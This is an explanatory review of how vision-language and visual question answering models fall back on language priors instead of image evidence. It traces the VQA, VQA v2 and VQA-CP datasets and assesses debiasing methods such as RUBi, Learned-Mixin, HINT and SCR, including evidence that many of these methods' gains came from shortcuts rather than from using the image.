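# Does training against prior-driven answers teach models to defer to evidence?

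## What is a prior-driven answer, and what would deferring to evidence look like?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about an image in words, has been a standard way to test these models since 2015. A recurring failure in these tests is that a model gives an answer that is usually true but wrong for the image. For example, when a photograph of a dog is edited to show five legs and a model is asked how many legs the dog has, it often answers four.

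Recent models still make this mistake on hard cases. In *BaseRSI* (2026), Zhang, Dong and colleagues showed four commercial models a picture of a five-legged wolf and asked for the number of legs, using various levels of reasoning effort. The picture comes from VLMBias, a benchmark of altered images that Vo, Dang and colleagues introduced in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025). Of 21 runs, 18 ended in "four", and only GPT-6.1 Terra answered five. Zhang and colleagues picked the wolf because it was difficult, so the count doesn't estimate how often models fail in general. The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B, the open model they were trying to improve, shows how the error comes about. It describes "a normal walking dog/canine" and then lists four legs, one after another.

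### Priors, language priors and hallucinations

A prior is what a model expects the answer to be before it uses the evidence it is given. A language prior is an expectation that comes from the wording of the question and the statistics of text. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) gives the classic examples from early visual question answering (VQA) systems, which overwhelmingly answered "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to questions beginning "what color is".

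Models can give prior-driven answers even when the question doesn't name the subject. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) replaced the subject's name in its counting questions with a generic word ("animal" for "parrot") and found almost no change in how often models gave the usual count. Apparently, recognizing the parrot in the picture was enough to prompt that answer. Wording had a small effect on answers about colour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) showed six models objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana, and asked about either "the banana" or "the object". Naming the banana lowered the probability of the answer "purple" by 0.04 to 0.09.

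A prior-driven answer follows the prior and would be the same if the evidence were different. An ordinary photograph cannot reveal this habit, because a model that says a normal dog has four legs may have counted them or guessed. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) notes that when prior and image agree, high accuracy may be indistinguishable from real use of the image. To measure how well a model can score by guessing, researchers can compute a blind baseline, its score when it receives the question without the image. They can also test the model on a counterfactual image, one altered so that the true answer differs from the usual one. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) extends this second test: a reliable model should change its answer when an edit reverses the truth, and keep it when an edit leaves the truth alone.

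"Hallucination" is a looser term. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) applies it to text that conflicts with either the image or established knowledge about the world. A narrower definition is more useful here, in which a hallucination is a statement about the input that the input does not support. If a model says that a dog in a picture has four legs, this is a hallucination when the dog has five but not when it has four, even if the model never used the picture. A model that miscounts a flock of birds also hallucinates, even if no prior favored the wrong number. Hallucinations and prior-driven answers therefore overlap, but a method can reduce one without reducing the other.

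Whether a statement counts as a hallucination also depends on which source has authority. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general factual questions might not. The paper calls the rule that settles such cases a conflict policy. For a question about what a photograph shows, the policy is normally that the photograph outranks general knowledge, though the model's impression of the photograph can still be wrong.

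### When should the image win?

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the first possibility were true than if the second were. Suppose that one dog picture in a thousand shows five legs and the rest show four, so the prior odds for five are 1 to 999. Suppose too that the photograph is sharp, and the visible detail is 10,000 times more probable if there are five legs than if there are four. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 10,000 to 999, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91% for five legs. The prior accounts for the remaining doubt, but the picture outweighs it.

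If the photograph is blurred, the apparent extra leg could be a shadow or a tail, and the likelihood ratio drops to 10. The odds of five legs are then 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. The picture is still evidence for five, but "four" is still the right answer. With these priors, five becomes more likely than four only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 999.

| Situation | Prior odds for five | Likelihood ratio | Probability of five |
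|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph | 1 to 999 | 10,000 | about 91% |
| Blurred photograph | 1 to 999 | 10 | about 1% |
| Black image | 1 to 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Blurred photograph, half of all pictures altered | 1 to 1 | 10 | about 91% |

Deferring to evidence, in the sensible sense, means weighing it this way. A model that instead always answers with whatever the image seems to show gets the sharp photograph right and the blurred one wrong. The two policies earn the same score on a test made only of sharp, altered photographs. Most counterfactual tests are of this kind because their makers reasonably want the true answer to be beyond dispute. Alzahrani and colleagues checked every image by hand, and the people they tested answered 97.5% of the altered ones correctly. Such a test can show that a model relies too heavily on its prior, but a high score cannot show that the model relies on its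 prior when it should.

The last row of the table shows that the right prior depends on the circumstances. Alzahrani and colleagues in effect tried to shift the prior by telling 16 models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. This information should change an ideal reasoner's prior a great deal, but the models' average accuracy on the altered images rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%.

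Models do respond to the quality of evidence, though. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models a text passage and an image that supported different answers, then gradually blurred the image and scrambled words in the passage. The models' preferences moved towards whichever source remained more legible. The researchers also measured each model's preference with only the passage, with only the image, and with neither, and used Bayes' rule to predict its preference with both. The strict rule explained 48 to 72% of the variation, depending on the model. Allowing each model its own fixed weights for text and image raised this to between 69 and 86%. The models therefore combined evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but with the wrong weights. The direction of the error varied,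 with two of the four models giving the image more weight than the text. The study did not vary the prior on its own, so it does not directly test conflicts between image and prior, such as the five-legged dog.

Xie and Alanwar come closer to that case by removing colour from their altered photographs in steps. In five of six models, the prior's influence grew as the colour faded, from 6–12% of the neutral answer on clean images to 10–36% at the fourth step. A prior should have more influence when the evidence is weaker, but we don't know whether the increase was the right size, because the Bayesian prediction they built for comparison failed its calibration check.

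The same arithmetic separates two causes of the same wrong answer: the model may receive weak evidence, or it may give strong evidence too little weight. Zhang and colleagues have a clear example of each. At its default resolution, their base model read the wolf through 84 image tokens, the patches into which a model divides a picture, and answered four in all ten runs. With 2,124 tokens, it answered five in all five runs. "Four" may have been a reasonable guess from the coarse view. For an Audi badge redrawn with five rings instead of four, quadrupling the tokens on the badge left the answer at four every time. The answer changed after an edit to the model's weights that carried an instruction to trust direct observation over the typical value. The model then answered five in six of seven runs. In the seventh, it cited the same instruction but counted six.

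A model's score can therefore improve for several reasons. It may make fewer wrong statements because its answers have become shorter or vaguer. It may use the image more, either because it perceives the image more accurately or because it has learned a rule to follow what the image shows. Or it may have become better at judging when the evidence should outweigh the prior. Only the last is deference to evidence in the Bayesian sense, and it is the hardest to measure.

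### Preference pairs and distribution shift

Many recent attempts to train the habit away use preference pairs. A pair consists of two answers to the same input, one marked as better. For the altered dog, the better answer might be "The dog has five legs" and the worse one "The dog has four legs". Training on thousands of such pairs raises the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model to score answers. The worse answers can come from the model itself; Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, mention a method that builds its pairs from the model's own hallucinated responses. Nothing in a pair specifies why one answer is better. A model can satisfy the objective by counting the legs in the picture, or it can take a text-only shortcut, a change in how it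 writes that makes no use of the image. If every altered mammal in the training set has one extra leg, a model can also satisfy the objective by always answering "five" when asked about legs.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Agrawal and colleagues created one by re-sorting existing VQA questions so that the common answers changed between training and test. For questions beginning "what sport", the most frequent answer was tennis in training and skiing in the test. The photographs were of the same general kind in both, so a system that had learned to recognize skiing should still have answered correctly, unlike one that had only learned to say "tennis". A shift can also lie in the wording. Qi and Wang retrained a model on its own mistakes about where objects are relative to each other, and it answered 92.9% of similar,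 held-out questions correctly. When they reworded the questions, the figure fell to 76.8%. Improvement on a kind of case that was absent from training is called transfer, and detecting it requires a test that includes a shift.

### Tests for a general disposition

Suppose a model trained on photographs of animals with an extra leg now counts the legs correctly. Its results on a series of increasingly demanding tests would show whether it has learned to weigh evidence against its priors in general.

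1. New images of the trained kind. The model gets an animal it never met in training, again with an extra leg.

2. New kinds of contradiction, such as a missing leg, a fourth stripe on a three-stripe shoe or a purple banana. Even neighbouring cases can differ here. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models fell back on the usual count for 64–67% of images with parts removed, against 22–36% of those with parts added.

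3. Missing evidence. The legs are out of the frame, or the image is black. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the prior stands where it was, so "four" remains a fair guess about dogs, but it is no report of the picture. The right response is abstention: saying that the question cannot be answered from what was given. Qi and Wang use black images to measure how much a model answers from the question alone, with the caution that a black image is itself an unusual input.

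4. Evidence in another form. A supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training, which is known as a knowledge conflict. Better eyesight is no help with this one, so success would suggest that the training had reached something more general than vision.

5. Cases in which the prior is right and the evidence poor, such as a blurred photograph or a document with a misprinted date. A model that has learned to obey its input can pass the second and fourth tests and will fail here. Good scores on ordinary pictures do not settle the matter. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put worked examples into the prompt and raised one large model's accuracy on prior-defying images by 27.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images barely moved. But in an ordinary image the evidence and the prior agree, and a model that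 merely obeyed the image would keep its score too.

A narrow fix passes the first test but fails later ones. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports a nearly pure case: two models trained to count legs on computer-drawn birds and quadrupeds went from 0% to between 22 and 35% on the altered animals of VLMBias, with smaller and less consistent gains on its other subjects. A narrow fix can also look good when tested only on held-back failures. Qi and Wang's retrained model answered 82.8% of these correctly, compared with 10.0% for the original model, and 88.9% of those that involved negation ("is there no toaster..."). Yet on negation questions not selected for failure, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. It had started making mistakes on negations about absent objects, and its training data contained few of those.

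## How was it discovered that early systems ignored the image?

### The first large dataset

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced the first large dataset for visual question answering, now called VQA v1, and checked from the start how far a system could get without the pictures. They had online workers write three questions about each of 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes. They described a smart robot that could recognize objects, places and facial expressions, and told the workers to stump it with a question that needed the image. Ten other people then answered each question. A system gets full marks for an answer if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial credit if one or two did.

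Most systems of the time chose their answers from a fixed list, in this case the 1,000 most common answers in the training data, instead of writing them word by word. One network turned the question into a list of numbers, another did the same for the image, and a classifier combined the two. For a blind baseline, the researchers left out the image and trained the rest of the system on questions alone.

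| Accuracy on VQA v1 (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7 | 70.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Most common answer for the type of question | 37.5 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 9.4 |
| Blind network | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Best network with the image | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| People without the image | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| People with the image | 83.3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |

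Seeing the image raised the network's accuracy by about seven points and people's by more than 40. Without the image, the network beat people by almost ten points. People know just as well that bananas are usually yellow, so the network's advantage must have come from something it learned about the dataset itself.

Part of the explanation is that the workers could see the picture when they wrote their questions. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) studied the dataset's companion set of clipart scenes, where "no" was correct for 98% of the questions beginning "are there leaves on". Most of the trees had leaves, but people only thought to ask when a tree was bare. Among the photographs, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. A system trained on such data learns priors about what people ask as well as about the world.

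The small gap in average accuracy between the blind network and the full one did not prove that systems ignored the image, because the full network may have received little useful information from it. The image network was built to recognize scenes and objects, and its summary of a photograph may have held little that was useful for counting. Adding the image raised accuracy on questions beginning "what is" from 23.6% to 34.3% but lowered it on those beginning "how many" from 43.8% to 40.3%.

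### Half a question, many images

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) looked at how individual answers changed with the input. They tested the basic design from 2015 and two systems that used attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of the image relevant to the question. One of the two attention systems had won the 2016 VQA competition.

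In one test, researchers fed the systems only the beginning of each question. After half the words, the basic system had already reached its final answer on 40% of questions, and the two attention systems had done so on 49% and 45%. For the question "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the basic system answered "2" after only the words "How many", and the rest of the question didn't change its answer. Because it settled on "2" before the question mentioned benches, the answer could not have come from looking at them.

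Another test kept the question the same and changed the image. The researchers found 263 questions, such as "How many zebras?", that appeared in the dataset with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, the basic system gave the same answer for at least half the images. The attention systems did so for 42% and 40% of the questions.

Repeating an answer can be right. The workers asked "What covers the ground?" only about pictures with snow on the ground, so a system that always said "snow" was always right. On questions where the systems repeated one answer for just over half the images, their accuracy was 56%, 60% and 73%, compared with 54%, 57% and 60% overall. The researchers therefore called the behaviour in some sense "correct". Training pushed the systems to match the statistics of the data, and in this data a repeated answer was often right.

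Ignoring the image led to errors when a familiar question had an unusual answer. For instance, the basic system could not name the colour of some green safety cones because the cones in its training data were orange.

### Two similar images for every question

One remedy was to build a dataset in which guessing from the question alone did not help. Zhang and colleagues' clipart study had tried this with yes/no questions, having workers edit each scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", they could drag the sun into open sky. A blind system gives both scenes the same answer, so it never gets both right. The study also tested a system that received a description of the whole scene. On the original questions it scored 78.5%, about the same as the blind system's 78.9%, and it got both scenes right in only 3.2% of pairs. Guessing at random for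 each scene would get both right in 25% of pairs. After training on the edited pairs, the same design got both right in 23.1% of pairs, and a version that focused on the objects named in the question did so in 34.7%.

Photographs were much harder to edit convincingly, so in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot and colleagues paired existing photographs instead. For each question and photograph in VQA v1, a worker looked at the 24 most similar photographs and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten more people then answered the question about the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

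The pairing matters more than the overall mix of answers. A dataset with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers could still be easy to guess if questions beginning "Is there a clock" nearly always had the answer "yes". In VQA v2, the same question has one answer for one photograph and a different answer for its partner. A guess that is right for one is wrong for the other, so a system that ignores the image can get at most half the answers right on complete pairs.

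Many pairs were incomplete. Workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. Some of the gaps were where priors are strongest. It was hard to find a banana that was not yellow, and there may have been no photograph in which the answer to "is the woman flying?" was "yes". Testing priors like these required altered images, such as the five-legged animals in VLMBias.

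| Accuracy (%) | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind network | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| Basic network with the image | 54.4 | 47.6 | 51.6 |
| Hierarchical co-attention | 57.1 | 50.3 | 54.6 |
| Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB), the 2016 winner | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

Every system trained on v1, including the blind network, lost six or seven points when tested on v2. MCB's lead over the blind network barely changed, from 12.2 points on v1 to 12.8 on v2, so the lost points were apparently ones the systems had gained by guessing rather than from the image. Training on v2 widened MCB's lead to 16.1 points. Some of that increase came from having twice as much data, but the lead was still 14.6 points with a v2 training set the size of v1's.

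Goyal and colleagues also used the pairs to check whether a system changed its answer when the photograph changed. When trained on v1, the hierarchical co-attention model gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and answered both correctly in 13.5%. After training on v2, the figures were 49.4% and 17.7%. The model now changed its answer more often, but when it did, both answers were correct only about a third of the time, much as before.

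Scores on VQA v2 later rose considerably, with the best at around 84% according to *From Image to Language* (2023), a review of the field. However, the training and test questions in v2 still had similar distributions of answers, so any priors that remained in the training data also helped on the test.

### Moving the common answers

Those priors lowered models' accuracy on the re-sorted questions in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. Agrawal and colleagues called the dataset VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from VQA v1 and another from VQA v2.

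1. Merge the published training and validation questions into one pool.

2. Sort the pool into groups that share both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes together with "What color is the plate?" and "white". The dog question with the answer "black" goes into a different group.

3. Take a group and put it in the test set, unless it is already in the training set.

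4. List the words in the test groups' openings and answers that the training set does not yet contain. Find the unassigned group that covers the most of them, and put it in the training set.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test set holds about a third of the data. Everything left over goes into the training set.

No combination of a question's opening words and its answer can then appear in both the training and test sets. Step 4 keeps the test fair by making sure that the answers are familiar. About 95% of the test answers are among the 1,000 most common answers in training, but in training they occur with other kinds of question.

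In *AdaVQA*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2021) report that "1" and "3" make up about 50% of the training answers to "how many" questions in v1, while "2" and "4" make up around 75% of the test answers. The answers to individual questions shift too. *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021) notes that in v2 the most common answer to "What color is the banana?" is "yellow" in training and "green" in the test.

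Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each system on ordinary VQA v2, then trained and tested it again on the re-sorted version.

| Accuracy (%) | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the type of question | 32.1 | 8.8 | 23.3 |
| Blind network | 43.0 | 16.0 | 27.1 |
| Basic network with the image | 51.6 | 19.7 | 31.9 |
| Neural module network | 51.6 | 27.5 | 24.2 |
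| Stacked attention network | 52.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

The drops were far larger than those from v1 to v2, and they did not depend on one particular split. When the researchers repeated the sorting with three other random seeds, the stacked attention network scored between 22.7% and 26.1% each time.

The drop in accuracy varied by question type. MCB fell from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes/no questions, which is worse than random guessing, and from 37.5% to 12.0% on questions about numbers. On all other questions it lost only 11 points. In v1, every system lost about 70% on questions beginning "is there a", for which the usual answer was "no" in training but the correct answer in the test was "yes".

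### What the drop shows

The re-sorting changed little except the link between how a question begins and its usual answer, so the drop is good evidence that the systems relied on that link.

This does not mean the early systems ignored the image. MCB still beat the blind network by 20 points on VQA-CP v2, compared with 17 on ordinary VQA v2. The stacked attention network beat it by nine points on both.

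A system can use the image exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes and still lose most of its accuracy when the proportions of answers change. Suppose that 90% of "is there a" questions in training have the answer "no", and that what the system detects in an image is five times more likely under the true answer than under the false one. When the object is present, the odds of "yes" are 1 to 9 before the system uses the image and 5 to 9 afterwards. The image raises the probability of "yes" from 10% to 36%, but the system still answers "no", as it does when the object is absent. It therefore scores 90% if the test has the same proportions as the training data and 10% if they are reversed. If the likelihood ratio were 20 instead of 5, the odds of "yes" when the object is present would be 20 to 9, and the system would get every question right in both tests.

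So the size of the drop depends on how well a system processes images as well as on how heavily it relies on its prior. The results fit this, since the basic network had the largest drop, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest the reason is that its image processing was the crudest. It was also not irrational for the imaginary system to rely on its prior, which was accurate for the data it had, because it had no information that the proportions would change.

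Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, describe a system that used the image but was still misled by how common an answer was in its training data. Shown a man eating a banana and asked what he was eating, it answered "hot dog", which was much more common in that data. Yet when they traced which parts of the picture affected its score for "banana", the banana itself had the most influence.

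On yes/no questions, though, some early models do seem to have mostly ignored the image. *Perceptual Score* (2021) measures how much accuracy a model loses when researchers remove the influence of the image. The models it tested had high accuracy on these questions but very low scores for image use.

A good score on VQA-CP is also ambiguous, because a system can get one by avoiding the answers that were common in training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that many methods had exploited this weakness. The test also cannot show whether a system relies on priors when it should. Agrawal and colleagues hoped that future systems would fall back on facts such as the usual colour of the sky when the visual evidence was unclear, but VQA-CP does little to reward this, since the usual answers in its training set are seldom right in its test set.

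## Did the first fixes make models look at the image?

The first fixes mostly did not make models look at the image. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed many ways to stop VQA systems from guessing, and the best accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from about 40% to almost 60%. Most of the gain came from yes/no and number questions, where a system can do well on the re-sorted test just by avoiding the answers that were common in training. The improvement nearly vanished on tests built around other shortcuts. Some smaller gains on open-ended questions held up.

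*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) groups the fixes into four families. Some change the design of the system, some use a second model that sees only the question, some train the system to rely on the image regions people consider important, and some rebalance the training data.

### Separating recognition from answering

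Alongside VQA-CP, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a system called GVQA, for "grounded" VQA. They reasoned that a question does two jobs. "What color is the plate?" tells a system to look at the plate, and also that the answer should be a colour. A system that learns both jobs together can end up learning that plates are white. GVQA splits them:

1. One part receives the question without its opening words, which makes it harder to learn the usual answer to "what color is the". It finds the relevant region of the image and scores about 2,000 concepts there, such as objects and colours.

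2. Another part reads the whole question but gets no image. It predicts what kind of answer is needed, choosing from 50 groups of related words.

3. A final part combines the two and picks the recognized concept that is of the right kind.

GVQA handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether the recognition part found any.

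GVQA, which was built on the stacked attention network, raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from that network's 25.0% to 31.3%. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 38.4% to 58.0%, though random guessing would have achieved more than half of that improvement. Accuracy on open-ended questions rose only from 21.7% to 22.1%. The checking step was essential. On the version of VQA-CP made from VQA v1, replacing the word extraction with an ordinary network that read the whole question cut yes/no accuracy from 64.7% to 36.0%, almost exactly the original network's score. On ordinary VQA v2, GVQA scored about four points lower than the network it was built on.

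### Training with a question-only model

A more popular approach keeps the main model's design and changes its training. A second model, which sees only the question, learns the usual answers. During training, a formula combines the two models' predictions, and the main model learns from the errors in the combined prediction. Researchers remove the question-only model before testing.

The simplest formula comes from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. If p is the main model's probability for an answer and b is the question-only model's, then

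combined probability ∝ p × b

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Clark and colleagues call this the bias product.

Suppose bananas are either yellow or green. The question-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, and the main model, which has learned nothing yet, gives each colour 0.5. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer.

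| | Yellow banana | Green banana |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability for the correct answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question-only model's probability for it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Combined probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loss of the main model alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss of the combination | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The combination already does well on yellow bananas, so the main model learns little from them. Each example moves the main model's scores in proportion to the probability that the combination gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.1 for a yellow banana and 0.9 for a green one, so each green banana counts nine times as much. If nine bananas in ten are yellow, the pushes towards yellow and green cancel out, and the main model gains nothing by favouring yellow in general. It can reduce the loss further only by using the image to tell yellow bananas from green ones.

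This is Bayes' rule again. The question-only model supplies the prior odds of 9 to 1, so the main model only needs to supply the likelihood ratio. Clark and colleagues derive their formula in much this way, assuming that the biased part of the input and the rest are independent once the answer is known. But removing the question-only model also removes the prior. Even if the training works perfectly, the main model then answers as if all answers were equally common, so it has no prior to use when the photograph is blurred.

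In practice the bias product barely helped, raising accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.2% to 39.9%. Two related methods did much better.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, multiply the main model's raw scores by a mask, a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each answer:

combined score = main model's score × sigmoid(question-only model's score)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the RUBi paper's banana example, the mask reduces the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and increases the loss on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. RUBi raised the baseline system's accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1%.

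Clark and colleagues' Learned-Mixin lets the main model decide, for each question and image, how much weight g to give the question-only model:

combined probability ∝ p × b^g

For a picture of two animals and the question "How many animals?", where the usual answer "2" is right, g was 5.61. For a picture of 17 birds, it was 0.17. Learned-Mixin reached 48.7%, but the main model can set g to zero and learn the prior itself. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty to discourage this. The resulting version, Learned-Mixin +H, reached 52.1%, though they chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, which they acknowledged as an important caveat.

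The weight g can also bias the main model against the usual answer. If g is 2, prior odds of 9 to 1 for yellow become 81 to 1. The true odds in the training data are still 9 to 1, so the main model has to supply odds of 1 to 9 for the combination to fit. It then favours green before it has used the image. On VQA-CP v2, where most of the test bananas are green, such a model would appear to be using the image. Clark and colleagues found overcorrection on a language task with an artificial clue to the answer, although it came from the bias product, not Learned-Mixin. When the clue was random, the bias product gave the answer the clue pointed to a probability of 22.5% and Learned-Mixin gave it 34.5%, compared with 33% for a neutral model.

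### Human attention and altered examples

HINT (Human Importance Aware Network Tuning) and SCR train a model to use the same parts of the image as people do. Both start by measuring how sensitive an answer is to each region, meaning how much the answer's probability changes when that region's features change slightly. According to *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020), HINT penalizes a model when it ranks the regions differently from human attention maps, which record the regions that people found relevant to the question.

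Wu and Mooney's self-critical reasoning (SCR) method penalizes a model in two cases. The first is when an unimportant image region affects the correct answer more than an important region does. The second is when the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

CSS, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains models on counterfactual examples. Wu and colleagues describe it as creating these examples by masking critical objects in the image or critical words in the question. If the banana in a picture is masked, for example, the picture no longer supports the answer "yellow". CSS can be added to other methods, and with Learned-Mixin +H it reached 59.0% on VQA-CP v2.

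The published results look quite different when split by answer type. UpDn, the usual starting point for these methods, first detects objects and then gives more weight to the relevant ones.

| Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi's baseline system | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12.8 | 43.2 |
| The same system with RUBi | 47.1 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 |
| UpDn | 39.7 | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 |
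| UpDn with Learned-Mixin | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin +H | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| UpDn with HINT | 46.7 | 67.3 | 10.6 | 45.9 |
| UpDn with SCR | 49.5 | 72.4 | 10.9 | 48.0 |

Yes/no accuracy rose by 25 to 30 points, but accuracy on "other" questions, such as those about colours, objects and activities, changed by two points at most. If the methods had taught models to look at the image, accuracy on these questions should have improved too.

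### High scores without an image

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed that a system can do well on VQA-CP without using the image or anything in the question beyond its first few words. They counted how often each answer followed each type of question in training, inverted the proportions, and drew answers at random using the inverted proportions. This scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, better than any published method at the time.

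Inverting works because the re-sorting made answers that are common in training rare in the test. If "yes" is correct for 10% of "is there a" questions in training and 90% in the test, a system that says "yes" at random 90% of the time will get 82% of the test questions right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

The researchers also tried two changes to UpDn. In one, they trained it normally but took its second-highest-scoring answer to every test question. In the other, they added a random-image penalty, pairing each training question with an image from a different question and penalizing the model for giving a high probability to the original answer. A model can avoid the penalty by checking whether the image supports the answer, but it can also reduce the penalty by giving common answers lower scores whatever the image. This shortcut is much like the text-only ones that preference training can reward.

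To measure how much these changes hurt performance, the researchers set aside 8,000 examples from the training data, with the same common answers as the rest. The last column of the table shows the results on these examples.

| Accuracy (%) | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Random answers, training proportions | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 37.6 |
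| Random answers, inverted proportions | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| UpDn, favourite answer ruled out | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| UpDn, moderate random-image penalty | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| UpDn, strong random-image penalty | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

The strong penalty raised the test score from 38.8% to 55.4%, more than any earlier method in the researchers' comparison. But it lowered accuracy on the held-out examples from 64.7% to 54.2% and left accuracy on "other" questions unchanged, so the model had mostly replaced one set of guesses with another.

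Teney and colleagues identified three faults in how the field was using VQA-CP:

1. Methods relied on how the test was built. Most of them were designed to weaken the link between a question's opening words and its answer, which is exactly the link that VQA-CP changes. Some used the question types from which the dataset was made. Such a method may do nothing about a bias that comes from somewhere else, such as the image.

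2. Researchers tuned their methods on the test set. VQA-CP has no separate validation set, so many of them used the test to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This favours whichever version happens to lean most strongly against the training answers, even if nobody intended that. A test of unfamiliar conditions also loses its point if the developers know the conditions.

3. Researchers checked for side effects on a different model. To show that a method did no harm under ordinary conditions, they trained a new copy on VQA v2 and tested it there. But the paired images in VQA v2 leave much less of a prior to invert. In this check the strong random-image penalty seemed to cost only 2.7 points, compared with 10.5 on the held-out examples.

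Researchers kept using question types after this critique. A year later, Guo and colleagues reported an average gain of about 15 points on VQA-CP from a training method that adjusts for how common each answer is within its question type.

### Random cues that worked as well as human ones

HINT and SCR seem less open to this criticism, because they train a model on where to look rather than on what to avoid saying. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the cued location mattered. They trained UpDn with the human cues, with reversed cues that marked the irrelevant regions as important, and with random cues, averaging each result over five runs.

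| Cues used in training | HINT, VQA-CP v2 test (%) | SCR, VQA-CP v2 test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the kinds of cue were not statistically significant. The models trained on human cues and those trained on bad cues were also either both right or both wrong on about 90 to 92% of the questions.

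Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making the model fit its training data less well, which weakened its priors. With human cues, accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. On ordinary VQA v2, where the priors still help, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model that had learned to use the image should have improved on both datasets.

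To test their explanation, they tried a penalty that doesn't use the image. It pushes the model's score for every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applying it to 1% of the training examples raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 48.9%. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 69.8%, while accuracy on number questions fell slightly. The usual yes/no answer flips between training and test, so even crudely weakening the model's preference for common training answers raises accuracy.

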